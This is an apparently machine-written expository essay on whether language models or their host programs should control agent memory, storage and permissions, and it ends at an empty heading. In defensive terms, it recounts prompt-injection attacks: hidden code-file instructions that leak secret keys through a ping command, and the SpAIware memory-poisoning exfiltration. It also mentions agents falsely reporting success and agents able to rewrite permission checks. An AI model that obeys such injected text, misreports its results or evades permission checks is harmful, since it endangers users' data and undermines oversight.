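# Whether the host program or the model should control memory and access in language agents

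## What the model and the host program each do in a language agent

A language agent is a computer system in which a language model and an ordinary program together carry out a task over many steps. The model takes in text, and in many current systems images, and returns text. The program does everything else. It sends the model its input, reads the reply, runs the command in it, keeps the files and records, and passes the result back to the model. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair software, and agents that browse websites or operate a desktop.

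*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares several early systems, across which the model's share of the decisions grew a good deal within about a year. SayCan, a kitchen robot from 2022, could choose only among 551 ready-made skills, such as "find the apple", which a language model helped to score. ReAct, also from 2022, had the model write out some reasoning before each action. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, proposed its own goals and wrote its own skills as code, which it kept for later use.

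Developers and researchers disagree about how much of the host program's work the model will, or should, take over. Some expect stronger models to handle the memory and control that the program supplies today. Others hold that the program must keep control of what information is kept and what the agent can access, however capable the model becomes. Both sides use the word "control" for several different jobs, which are easiest to tell apart by following an agent through its work.

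### A model that keeps nothing between calls

A deployed language model ordinarily retains nothing from one call to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and answering a request does not change them. Sumers and colleagues describe such a model with the computing term *stateless*. When a chatbot appears to recall the start of a conversation, the host program has sent the model the whole conversation again.

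According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers who call Claude models directly must send the full conversation history with every request. The earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude, since developers can write them by hand. A model's only evidence of what it did earlier is therefore text that another program supplied.

Providers have begun to store the conversation history themselves. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, keep a conversation so that each later request sends only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. This moves storage from the developer's machine to the provider's, but the model still retains nothing between requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's Codex instead resends the whole history each time.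 It doesn't use a comparable OpenAI option, partly because that option would require OpenAI to store data that some customers have told it not to keep.

### The agent loop

Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the loop runs in Codex. The host program first assembles the context from instructions specific to the model, definitions of the tools the model may request, a description of the sandbox (an isolated environment in which the agent's code runs with limited access), rules on when to ask the user for permission, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. All of this has to fit in the context window, the text and images a model can take in during one call.

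The model then returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The request is only text at this point. As Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, "A proposal is not an executed action." They make the host responsible for validating the request, rejecting it if necessary, and otherwise carrying it out and observing what happens.

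Once the command has run, Codex appends the request and the output to the history and calls the model again with the longer text. It leaves the earlier text unchanged at the front so the provider can reuse computation from the previous call. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. They end when the model returns a message without a tool call, so in Codex the model usually determines when the work is finished.

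The history may outgrow the model's context window. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. In the early implementation, the user had to start compaction by hand, and the model wrote a readable summary. Codex now starts it automatically when the history passes a set length, and sends the history to a special OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items. One of these items is encrypted, so Codex can store it and send it back on the next call but cannot read it.

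The description of the sandbox is part of the model's input, and the model can misinterpret it or fail to follow it. The sandbox itself restricts commands regardless of that input. Bolin notes, however, that it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to external services, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

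### What counts as the host program

The host program is the code around the model that calls the model, stores its state and executes its actions. Engineers more often say "harness" or "scaffold". Both words mean the host program here, though their usage varies elsewhere. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) begins with one of its authors asking what people mean by the two terms. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

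Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, define the host by what it controls: what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. They wrote the host's policy, such as how to divide a task and when to retry, in plain language for a model to interpret, and kept exact mechanisms such as running tools, sandboxing and logging in code. So a model could do the part of the host's work that requires judgement.

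*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It requires a harness to have a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. A file system that blocks deletions would meet the last condition, while a prompt asking the model not to delete files would not. De Macedo includes this condition because an agent that hits an obstacle may report a success that never happened, and something other than the agent's own report has to catch the error.

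When a host program "decides" something, it applies a rule that a person set earlier. That person may be a developer at the company that sells the agent, an administrator, or a user who ticked a box in the settings.

### Kinds of memory and kinds of action

CoALA, a framework by Sumers and colleagues, borrows its categories from cognitive architectures, older programs that imitated human thinking with explicit rules. It gives an agent four kinds of memory. *Working memory* holds what matters for the present decision, including recent observations, current goals and intermediate results. It includes more than what is in the context window. The host builds each prompt from part of working memory, then writes the parsed reply back into it.

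The other three kinds of memory are long-term. *Episodic memory* stores the agent's past experience, such as a record of earlier attempts at a task. *Semantic memory* stores knowledge about the world and about the agent itself. For example, after failing at a household task, an agent called Reflexion stored the remark that there was no dishwasher in the kitchen, which was then available on later attempts. *Procedural memory* is knowledge of how to act, held implicitly in the model's weights and explicitly in the agent's code. Voyager's library of Minecraft skills is an example of the explicit kind.

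Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than writing to the other two long-term stores, because a bad write can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. They therefore advise letting a shopping assistant read and add to its record of dealings with customers, but only read the stock list and its own code.

CoALA divides actions into internal ones, which work on memory, and external ones, which interact with the outside world. The internal actions are *reasoning*, which updates working memory; *retrieval*, which reads from long-term memory into working memory; and *learning*, which writes to long-term memory. External actions are called *grounding* and include moving a robot arm, talking to a person and navigating a website. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them, selects one and executes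 it. Learning can be one of the proposed actions, so an agent may choose when to write to long-term memory, although most agents at the time did so on a fixed schedule.

This division requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, which is not obvious for software. Sumers and colleagues use two criteria to draw it, controllability and coupling. They count the live Wikipedia as external because other people may change it unexpectedly. An offline copy that only the agent may write to is controllable, so they count it as internal memory. Similarly, running code is an internal action if it happens on an internal virtual machine and an external action if it happens on an outside machine. Coupling concerns whether components belong to the same agent. For example, a prompt that proposes plans and another that evaluates them form a single agent if each was designed for the other. If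 they are useful separately, it may be better to treat them as two agents.

The agent extends well beyond the model under the controllability criterion. It includes the offline Wikipedia, which is stored on a disk that the host program manages. If a second program gains the right to write to that copy, the copy becomes part of the environment, even if its contents have not changed. Sumers and colleagues regard these dilemmas as mainly conceptual and let practitioners choose whichever framing suits their work, provided they are consistent. For the dispute over control, the fact that the boundary depends on access rights matters more than whether the copy is called agent or environment.

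### Six things that can outlast a call

Memory is only part of what survives a call. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research up to the end of August 2026, distinguish six kinds of persistence:

- Interaction persistence: the conversation carries over from one turn to the next.
- Task persistence: a job can pause and resume, or continue while the user is away.
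- Episodic memory: observations and reflections remain available across separate encounters.
- Skill persistence: procedures learned in one task remain executable in another.
- Environmental persistence: the world stays changed, or goes on changing, outside the agent's view.
- Authority persistence: the agent still has credentials or permission to act after the original interaction has ended.

Most of these have some counterpart among CoALA's memories, but the last two do not because they are not memories. A cancelled booking stays cancelled whether or not any model has a record of it, and an access token works for any program that holds it.

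Zhu and Cai argue that lasting permission creates a different kind of risk from lasting memory. An agent that runs on a schedule and keeps modifying live systems may encounter policies that have changed since someone approved it, assumptions that have expired, or people nobody had considered. It therefore needs conditions for renewing its permission, a way to revoke that permission, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records. Well-known demonstrations of persistent agents don't address this. In Generative Agents, 25 simulated characters kept memories and planned their days in a small game world, but this gave them no legitimate claim to act repeatedly on anyone's behalf. Zhu and Cai also find the public evidence much stronger for agents that complete bounded episodes than for agents that manage obligations over weeks or months.

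### A failing test, from request to push

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing software test and to push the change, which means sending it to the shared repository where colleagues will build on it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence for a real product: the agent searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, runs tests to verify the fix, and commits the change if the user asks. (A commit records a change in the project's history and, until someone pushes it, only in the local copy.)

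Each step involves three jobs: deciding what to do next, storing a record or executing an action, and authorising, which means ruling on whether an action or a write to memory is allowed. Zhu and Cai draw a similar distinction for calls to outside services, separating the model's proposed action, the host's policy decision and the service's final authorisation. The table shows how the three jobs are divided in one ordinary set-up, though products differ in the details.

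| Step | Who decides | Who stores or executes | Who authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load project notes, tools and the request | Host, by preset rules | Host | User, through the settings |
| Run the failing test | Model | Host, in the sandbox | Host, under a standing rule |
| Open the source files | Model | Host | Host, by its list of readable folders |
| Edit the code | Model | Host, on the local disk | Host, by its list of writable folders |
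| Run the test again, then continue or stop | Model, unless the host insists on a pass | Host | Host, under the same standing rule |
| Save a note for later sessions | Model | Host, in a memory file | Host, by its rule on memory writes |
| Commit the change | User asks; model chooses its contents | Host, in the local history | User, by asking for it |
| Push the change | User asks; model chooses the command and the moment | Host sends it with a stored credential; the repository service keeps it | User or host policy first, then the repository service |

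The developer can undo nearly everything before the commit. The edits stay in a sandbox and version control shows every changed line, which is why Zhu and Cai find agents' work unusually easy to inspect in software. A passing test is still weak evidence that a repair is good, because the agent may have misunderstood what the code was for, and any new tests it wrote can contain the same misunderstanding.

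In Claude Code, the model may write the notes in its memory file, but the host program determines which of them load at the start of each session. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit comes first. A wrong note near the top, such as one saying that a certain test always fails and is safe to ignore, will therefore keep loading in later sessions, while a correct note on line 201 will not load.

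The push moves the change out of the sandbox and into a repository that other people share, where it persists. The repository service separately checks whether the credential allows writing to that branch, and the model has no part in this check. If the credential stays in place afterwards, the agent also keeps some authority, and a later session could push again without anyone approving it.

Each of the three jobs can be reassigned without changing the other two. A stronger model may find the bug sooner and need fewer rules about retries, but the files are still on the developer's disk and the service still checks the credential. If the provider takes over storage of the history, nobody gains permission to push. A user who clicks "always allow" changes the authorisation but not the model or the storage.

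"Who controls the agent?" is therefore three questions, and a claim about one doesn't settle the other two. The forecast that models will take over memory could mean that the model chooses what to write down, which it already does in the example. It could mean that the record itself moves into the model's weights or a very long context, as Sumers and colleagues imagine for a future system. Or it could mean that nothing outside the model reviews what it writes. The demand that the host keep control is also ambiguous, since a developer could leave every choice about the repair to the model and still put a reference monitor between the agent and the shared repository. A reference monitor is a component that checks every security-relevant request and that the agent can neither bypass nor alter.

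## The case that stronger models will take over memory and control

Sumers and colleagues ended their 2023 framework paper by asking how the design of agents would change if language models became much more powerful. Agent design had already changed a good deal as models improved. Researchers who wanted GPT-2 to choose actions had to combine it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. GPT-3 could pick up a new language task from a few examples in its prompt, but models began to check and correct their own output somewhat reliably only with GPT-4.

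They then imagined a future model, GPT-N, that would do the work of CoALA's separate parts inside its context window. It would list all the possible actions, simulate and evaluate each one, and keep its entire long-term memory written out in a very long context. A still more powerful GPT-N+1 would remember, simulate and choose in its internal computation, then produce the next action without any written reasoning for a person to read.

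Sumers and colleagues thought both cases unlikely in the immediate future, but noted that language models' abilities had been difficult to predict. They expected smaller changes sooner. For example, a longer context window could make long-term memory less important, and better reasoning could let an agent plan further ahead. They thought that even if GPT-N+1 arrived, their framework might help researchers find and interpret its circuits.

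GPT-N would not fully take over memory, because its memory sits in the context window and some program would still have to save that text and send it back with each call. GPT-N+1 would need another way to keep what it learned from one day to the next. One possibility, which Sumers and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the paper, is for the agent to keep training its own model on its experience. In 2023 this was expensive and people decided when to do it, but Sumers and colleagues thought cheaper training might let agents decide when and how to do it.

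### How the argument runs

By 2026, engineers who build agents were making a similar forecast from experience. Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, gives the fullest written version. The argument has four premises:

1. Much of a host program exists to make up for things the model does badly.
2. Models get better at those things.
3. Developers train models inside the agent loop, so the model learns behaviour that host code used to supply.
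4. The old host code then does nothing useful, or holds the stronger model back, and developers delete it.

Lee supports the claim about weaknesses with a short history. In 2023 models had small context windows, so developers built retrieval systems that cut documents into chunks, searched them, ranked the results and passed the best few to the model. In 2024 models could not reliably call tools in a loop, so developers fixed the order of the steps in code. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a post about its service for running long tasks, says more generally that host programs encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own, which can become outdated as models improve.

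A modest improvement in the model can make a large difference over a long task. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, calculates that a model which gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). He uses this to explain the failure of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which in spring 2023 handed whole tasks to models that were not ready for them. At 99% per step, the same calculation gives 82%. The calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can see a failing test and try again. Still, it shows why step-by-step supervision by the host might be essential for one model and mostly unnecessary for its successor.

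The third premise is about how the model learns the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens the choices that led to success. OpenAI used this method to train codex-1, a 2025 coding model, on real-world coding tasks. Lee points out that if the host automatically retries every failed tool call during training, the model never has to learn to recover from a failure. Without automatic retries, training can reward the model for recovering. Lee therefore wants developers to give models as much freedom as possible in training, even if they restrict the finished product tightly. McAteer describes a repeating loop in which developers train the model, the model absorbs some function of the host, and engineers remove the code that performed it. He counts compaction, which OpenAI has trained a later Codex model to handle, among the functions already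 absorbed.

A model trained inside a host program learns to work with that host's tool descriptions, loop and context layout, and Lee says it often performs worse when another company's host runs it. This complicates the forecast, because the training that makes some host code redundant can also make the model more dependent on the code that remains.

Lee's main evidence that leftover code does harm is an account by Lance Martin, a developer who built a research assistant called open-deep-research. In the first version, a model divided each request into report sections, parallel workers researched and wrote them, and a final step joined the results. Martin chose this design because tool calling was unreliable. Once tool calling improved, he gave the work to several agents that could call tools, but he still had them write their sections in parallel. The agents communicated poorly and produced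 disjointed reports. The system improved when Martin moved all the writing into one step at the end. His account shows that old structure can hurt results, but not that removing all structure is best, since the better version still had a fixed final step that he had chosen. It is also one developer's experience, without a controlled comparison.

### The bitter lesson, applied to agents

Supporters of this view often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, methods that use growing computing power have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. Hand-written chess heuristics, for example, lost to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Lee compares the host's fixed plans and routing rules to those heuristics. He also borrows a rule from the AI researcher Hyung Won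 Chung, who advised adding the structure that today's computing power requires and removing it later, because it becomes a bottleneck. Chung was talking about the internal design of models, and Lee extends the rule to the code around them.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, took this position in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He had worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Brown said that "the ideal harness is no harness" and called host programs a crutch. When people began testing models on the game Pokémon, he opposed building a special host to help OpenAI's model do well. He preferred to run the model o3 without one, accept that it would not get very far, and wait for general improvements to raise the score.

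Brown expected many of the systems developers were then building to be "washed away by scale". He still considered extra code worth having if it improved a product now, but he warned developers against spending six months on something they might soon throw out. He also acknowledged that he could be wrong about routers, which choose the model that handles each request.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, says his team has a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. In a February 2026 interview, The Light Cone's *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, he estimated that code around the model might improve performance by 10 to 20%, until the next model erases the gain. A team can build the code and later rebuild it, or wait a few months and get the improvement from the next model. He advised treating all such code as technical debt, meaning work that will have to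 be redone, and said that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier.

One of the features Cherny expected to disappear was plan mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing any code. The feature adds a sentence to the prompt asking the model not to code yet. Cherny suggested that users might not need it in a month, though he was starting about 80% of his own sessions in it. He also said that a year earlier he would have given the text terminal, where Claude Code began, another three months, but people were still using it.

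Both men work for companies that sell models, and a customer who expects the next model to replace host code has less reason to buy that code from someone else. Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) sets their statements beside those of developers who sell host programs, and observes that each camp is trying to sell its own product. The camps overlap, since Anthropic and OpenAI also supply host programs. Benchmark comparisons of host programs don't show which camp is right. Cases where developers have removed parts of their host programs are better evidence than either man's predictions.

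### What models have already taken over

The clearest case is reasoning, which ReAct obtained with a prompt. Developers later built systems that used many separate calls to models such as GPT-4o to write a plan, carry out its steps, and revise it after reflecting on the results. According to Brown, OpenAI's reasoning models made this machinery unnecessary because developers could put the same question to the model directly, and in many ways the machinery made the results worse. Lee reports the same change in agents, where a single model now plans, acts and revises as it goes. The host still runs the loop and executes the tool calls, but the model has taken over many of the decisions about what to consider next.

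Anthropic gives a smaller example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it approached the limit of its context window, which some people called "context anxiety". Anthropic added context resets to the host program so that the model could continue in a fresh context. When Anthropic ran the same host with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Sonnet and Opus are different lines of model, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or training made the difference. It does show that a component can be necessary for one model and useless for another from the same company. Anthropic's claim that the resets became useless is weaker than Brown's claim that extra machinery makes results worse.

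Developers have also cut instructions from the prompt. McAteer reports that the Claude Code team recently deleted 80% of the product's system prompt, the standing instructions that the host sends to the model. Members of the team told the programmer Simon Willison that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for their newer models, according to the edited transcript on his weblog. The AI Corner's newsletter article *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* says the team deletes the whole prompt, runs the product, and restores only the lines that fix a failure it observes. The team repeats this with each new model.

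The 80% figure shows only that the model needs less advice. Deleting advice leaves the sandbox and other enforced limits in place. McAteer also gives no scores from before and after the deletion.

Lee includes memory among the things being absorbed. Developers used to build databases for memory, with their own search and summarising systems. Anthropic's design for long-running agents instead uses a progress file, a list of features still to build, and the project's version history, all of which the model can read and write as ordinary text. This design removes the specialised machinery for choosing and retrieving memories, but still keeps the files on a disk outside the model.

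### Taking over strategy, or storage and permission too

These cases support a modest version of the forecast, in which the model takes over strategy. It chooses the steps, looks up what it needs, writes its own notes, and determines when to retry or stop. In the full version, the model also takes over storage and permission, so it would hold lasting records itself and no outside component would approve or block its actions. The four premises have to be tested separately for strategy, storage, and permission, because the host doesn't handle all three for the same reason.

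The argument has some force for storage, because host storage makes up for a limitation of the model that continual training might one day remove. But the host also keeps records for reasons unrelated to the model's capability. In Anthropic's service, the session log, an append-only record of events, is stored outside both the model and the loop that calls it. If the loop crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. A better model would not make this record redundant, because it is meant to survive the failure of the rest of the system. The post that calls the context resets dead weight also describes the log as part of a design meant to outlast today's host programs.

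The strongest argument for giving the model control over permissions comes from Lee, who doubts that external restrictions can keep up with more intelligent models. A list of permitted tools may go out of date within days, and a capable enough agent will eventually find a gap. Lee would rather penalise harmful actions during training, so that the model learns not to attempt them. He calls this aligning the model from the inside out, and thinks it is the only kind of alignment that scales with capability.

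There is some evidence that training can reduce the weaknesses that permission checks guard against. One is prompt injection, where someone tries to redirect an agent's actions by hiding instructions in material it reads. In July 2026 Cherny called Claude Opus 5 Anthropic's "least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that trend continues, one reason for outside checks will weaken.

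Lee still calls the checks necessary, and wants a deployed agent to have only the access it needs, with everything else denied by default. His argument shows that a capable enough model can get round a restriction, which is a reason to train the model well in addition to restricting it. Without the restriction, the user would have no protection when the training failed.

A permission check also serves a different purpose from a retry rule. A bank may require a second signature on a large payment however competent the first clerk is. McAteer expects models to absorb memory, tool selection and the coordination of several agents, but he expects permissions to remain in the host, along with identity, trust and people's ability to see what the agent is doing. "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions," he writes. If the model that proposes to push a change also decides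 whether it may, the owner of the repository no longer has a separate decision to make.

In Brown's chess example, too, something other than the model applies the rules. His interviewer asked whether code that checks for a valid move counts as a harness. Brown was happy to give the model a tool for checking moves, which it could use or ignore, and thought it reasonable that a model which made an illegal move should lose the game. AlphaZero likewise learned for itself how to play well but could not change which moves were legal. Sutton's lesson is about how to build systems that perform well, and it gives no reason to let a system set the limits on its own actions.

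The products follow this division too. McAteer notes that when Claude Code put the model in charge of the loop in February 2025, it replaced human approval of every change with permission rules. Some authorisation moved from the user to rules in the host, but none moved to the model. Cherny says that Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, runs all its code in a virtual machine and has protections against deletions. He expects better models to replace scaffolding, but his company added these guardrails when it released the product to a wider public.

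Deleting a component to see what goes wrong would mislead a team that tried it on permission checks. The method works for prompt instructions because a missing instruction soon causes visible mistakes. But a check that blocks one disastrous command in 100,000 would probably have nothing to block during the trial, so the team would conclude that it was unnecessary.

Outdated assumptions about what a model can't do can even be a reason for more outside control. Anthropic considered protecting its credentials by limiting what each one could do, but noted that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited credential, and that Claude is getting smarter. It chose to keep the credentials out of reach of the sandbox where Claude's code runs. So although a more capable model let Anthropic drop the host's context resets, the prospect of a more capable model led it to build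 a stronger barrier around credentials.

Some designs fall between the modest and full versions. Browser Use, a company that makes software for controlling web browsers, has a host program of about 600 lines, part of which the agent can edit. If the function for uploading a file is missing, the agent writes one and continues. The model then supplies host code as well as strategy. That is harmless enough for an upload function, but a permission check kept in the same editable file would be ineffective because the agent could rewrite it.

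McAteer expects the host to become an interface that manages demands on a person's attention, including which decisions the agent may make alone and which need approval. He also wants it to learn from each correction the person makes. If the system learns that a user always approves a kind of action and stops asking, it has begun to take over some of the permission decisions that McAteer says a model cannot absorb.

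## The case that the host program must keep storage and access

About fifty years ago, computer security researchers trying to protect shared computers worked out the main argument for checking an agent's actions outside the model. They assumed that some programs on these computers might be hostile and asked how to keep the rest of the system safe. A second argument, from people who study agents, concerns records and rules that someone has to be able to read, correct or reuse. Neither argument requires the host program to decide what the agent does next, although some researchers want that as well.

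### Anderson's reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on the same computer. The usual defence was to put a barrier around the machine and clear everyone inside it to the highest level. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, explained why this would not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run programs that altered the operating system. Commercial systems guarded only against accidents, because their designers had dismissed a deliberate attack from inside as unrealistic.

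The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. When a program requests access to a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the request against a list of what the program may do on its user's behalf. Anderson draws this list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". An outside authority fills in the table, and the requesting program cannot change it.

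Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every request, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. "Tiger teams" had been attacking computers to look for flaws, and every known team had got in. Anderson pointed out that if a team found nothing, the system's security would still be unknown.

The report used these requirements to fault GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call GCOS III to read or write data, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware didn't check every request. GCOS III was also far too big to be the monitor itself, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software, and testers had already broken into it.

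An agent's host program can fail in the same way. If the same code trims the history, formats tool results, loads plug-ins and approves commands, nobody can test it completely, and a plug-in may be able to change it, even though it runs outside the model. Anderson's argument is a reason to trust a small component that does little besides check access, but not the rest of the host.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. The two that matter most here are quoted on a web page called *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. *Complete mediation* means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." A ban on changing files outside the project therefore has to hold whether the agent uses an editing tool, a shell command or a script it wrote itself. *Least privilege* means that a program or user should have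 only the privileges its job requires. An agent repairing a failing test doesn't need to read customer records, so it would have no access to them.

Another of the eight principles is separation of privilege. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates it with a missile launch that needs two parties to agree. The bank's second signature on a large payment is an everyday example.

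Saltzer and Schroeder also define *confinement* as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A company that lets an agent read private source code needs confinement, and controlling which files the agent may open doesn't provide it.

### The confused deputy

Checking every request can still fail if the check doesn't identify whose authority the request uses. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran its compiler, a program that translates code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it save these statistics, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home folder, where the company also kept its billing records.

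One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that folder. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler needed Tymshare's permission to write the statistics and the customer's permission to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission to use for each write. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the extra permission. Tymshare first let programs switch between the two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two.

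Hardy's preferred solution is the *capability*. Saltzer and Schroeder define this as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access the object it names. Tymshare would give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would supply a ticket for the output file. A customer with no ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to that file.

Agents often act with the authority of several people while reading text written by others. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a host program for agents, lists the confused deputy among the threats the program is designed to handle. In its version, the model uses a legitimate capability on behalf of the wrong person or for the wrong purpose.

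*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses an attack on Claude Code that fits this description. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and put them in the address for a `ping` command, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Looking up that address sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping` without asking. The agent had permission to read the keys and use the developer's network connection, which the attacker did not have.

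Unlike Hardy's compiler, a language model may detect that sending keys to a stranger has nothing to do with repairing a test, and a better model would presumably detect this more often. But when the model misses it, the developer's permissions still allow the command. If the agent had access to the repository but no general access to the network, the command would fail whether or not the model detected the problem.

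### A security argument that holds for any model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalises this point. It treats the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, assuming nothing about whether the model is well behaved, mistaken, under an attacker's influence or pursuing an aim of its own. Security has to depend instead on the *trusted computing base*, the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. These include the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and the reference monitor, but not the model or most tools.

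Updates to lasting state need checking, as do commands and network connections. The SpAIware attack exploited the lack of such a check in ChatGPT's app for Mac. A malicious website or document caused the app to save the attacker's instructions in its Memories feature. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text. Closing the document would not have ended the attack, because the instructions were saved in memory. A check on what outside material could write to memory would have prevented this. A limit on which servers the app could contact would have stopped the leak even after the instructions were saved.

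In *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) mathematically model a small kernel that checks each tool call for permission, resource limits and any required human approval. They prove by induction that the system stays safe whatever the model outputs. In outline, if the system is within its limits before a step, and the kernel admits only permitted steps, the system is still within its limits afterwards. The proof assumes that the checks themselves are correct and that every action goes through them.

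They also ran seven business tasks, five times each, on seven models from three providers. With one of their two interfaces, each model completed between 21 and 35 of its 35 runs. The limits on what the agents could do stayed the same throughout. The tasks measured completion, not resistance to determined attackers, so the security claim depends on the proof and its assumptions.

### Why a more capable model does not answer it

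Training a model to refuse bad actions makes them less likely, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If, for example, each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A reference monitor that forbids the action and works correctly blocks it however many times the attacker tries. This argument holds if the model's failure rate is at all above zero, but the actual rate for current models has to be measured.

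*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives another reason, which would apply even to a model that no one could trick. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous. A developer who asks an agent to tidy up a repository may or may not want it to delete a colleague's old branch. A more capable model will guess better, but the colleague might reasonably want more than a good guess, and an explicit rule settles who may delete the branch.

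The guarantee is seriously limited because a monitor enforces only what its policy expresses. A rule can name a folder or a server, but "Do not share sensitive data" is much harder to write as a rule, since what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. According to the paper, reliably translating such instructions into formal rules is an unsolved problem. If another model writes the policy or acts as the monitor, the checks become probabilistic too. A monitor can therefore keep a model away from things it should never touch, but much still depends on the model's judgement within the permitted area, where a harmful commit to the right branch, for example, would be allowed.

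Confinement is difficult for a related reason. Security systems can label data as secret and track where it goes, but a model combines all its input when it produces an answer. At present the only safe assumption is that the answer carries every label on the input. After a few steps nearly everything is labeled secret, and the labels no longer help decide what the agent may send.

### What people need to inspect, change and reuse

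People want records even when nobody is attacking the system, so storage needs an argument separate from security. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs that move work out of the model into stored memories, written procedures and fixed interfaces. It compares these aids to a shopping list, which lets the shopper recognise each item instead of having to recall it. Recognising is easier, though the shopper's memory is no better.

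Zhou and colleagues offer four criteria for whether something belongs in the model's weights or outside them:

- *How often it changes.* Interfaces to other software and the structure of an organisation change too quickly for retraining, which can also make a model forget things it knew. Developers can correct an outside record immediately and keep its earlier versions. General language ability changes slowly and fits well in the weights.
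- *How widely people reuse it.* Agents running on different models can share a written procedure. A procedure for a single unusual task may not be worth writing down.
- *Whether anyone has to audit it.* People can inspect, approve and undo changes to an outside record or rule much more easily than changes to weights. Zhou and colleagues think this matters more as an agent's actions become more consequential.
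- *What it costs.* Searching an outside store takes time, and whatever the search returns uses up space in the context window. Too much material there can make the model's answers worse.

In the failing-test example, knowledge of the programming language belongs in the weights. The command that runs this project's tests is better kept in a project file, because it may change next month and several agents may need it. The audit criterion alone is enough reason to keep the record of who approved the push outside the model. If only the model held that record, an auditor would have to rely on the agent under investigation.

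Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that as models improve, some functions move from the host program back into the model. A model that reliably produces well-formed output needs less code to check its format, and one that makes good use of a long context may need only a simple memory system. They also expect movement in the other direction, since elaborate host programs require models to follow strict formats and cooperate with permission checks.

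This concession barely weakens the case for outside records, because none of Zhou and colleagues' examples of functions moving inward is a permission or an audit trail. But it does mean that the criteria don't favor host code in general. For instance, cheap and reliable continual training would weaken the argument from frequent change but not the argument from audit. The criteria are also a way of reasoning about designs, not the result of an experiment.

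### Managed Agents as a worked example

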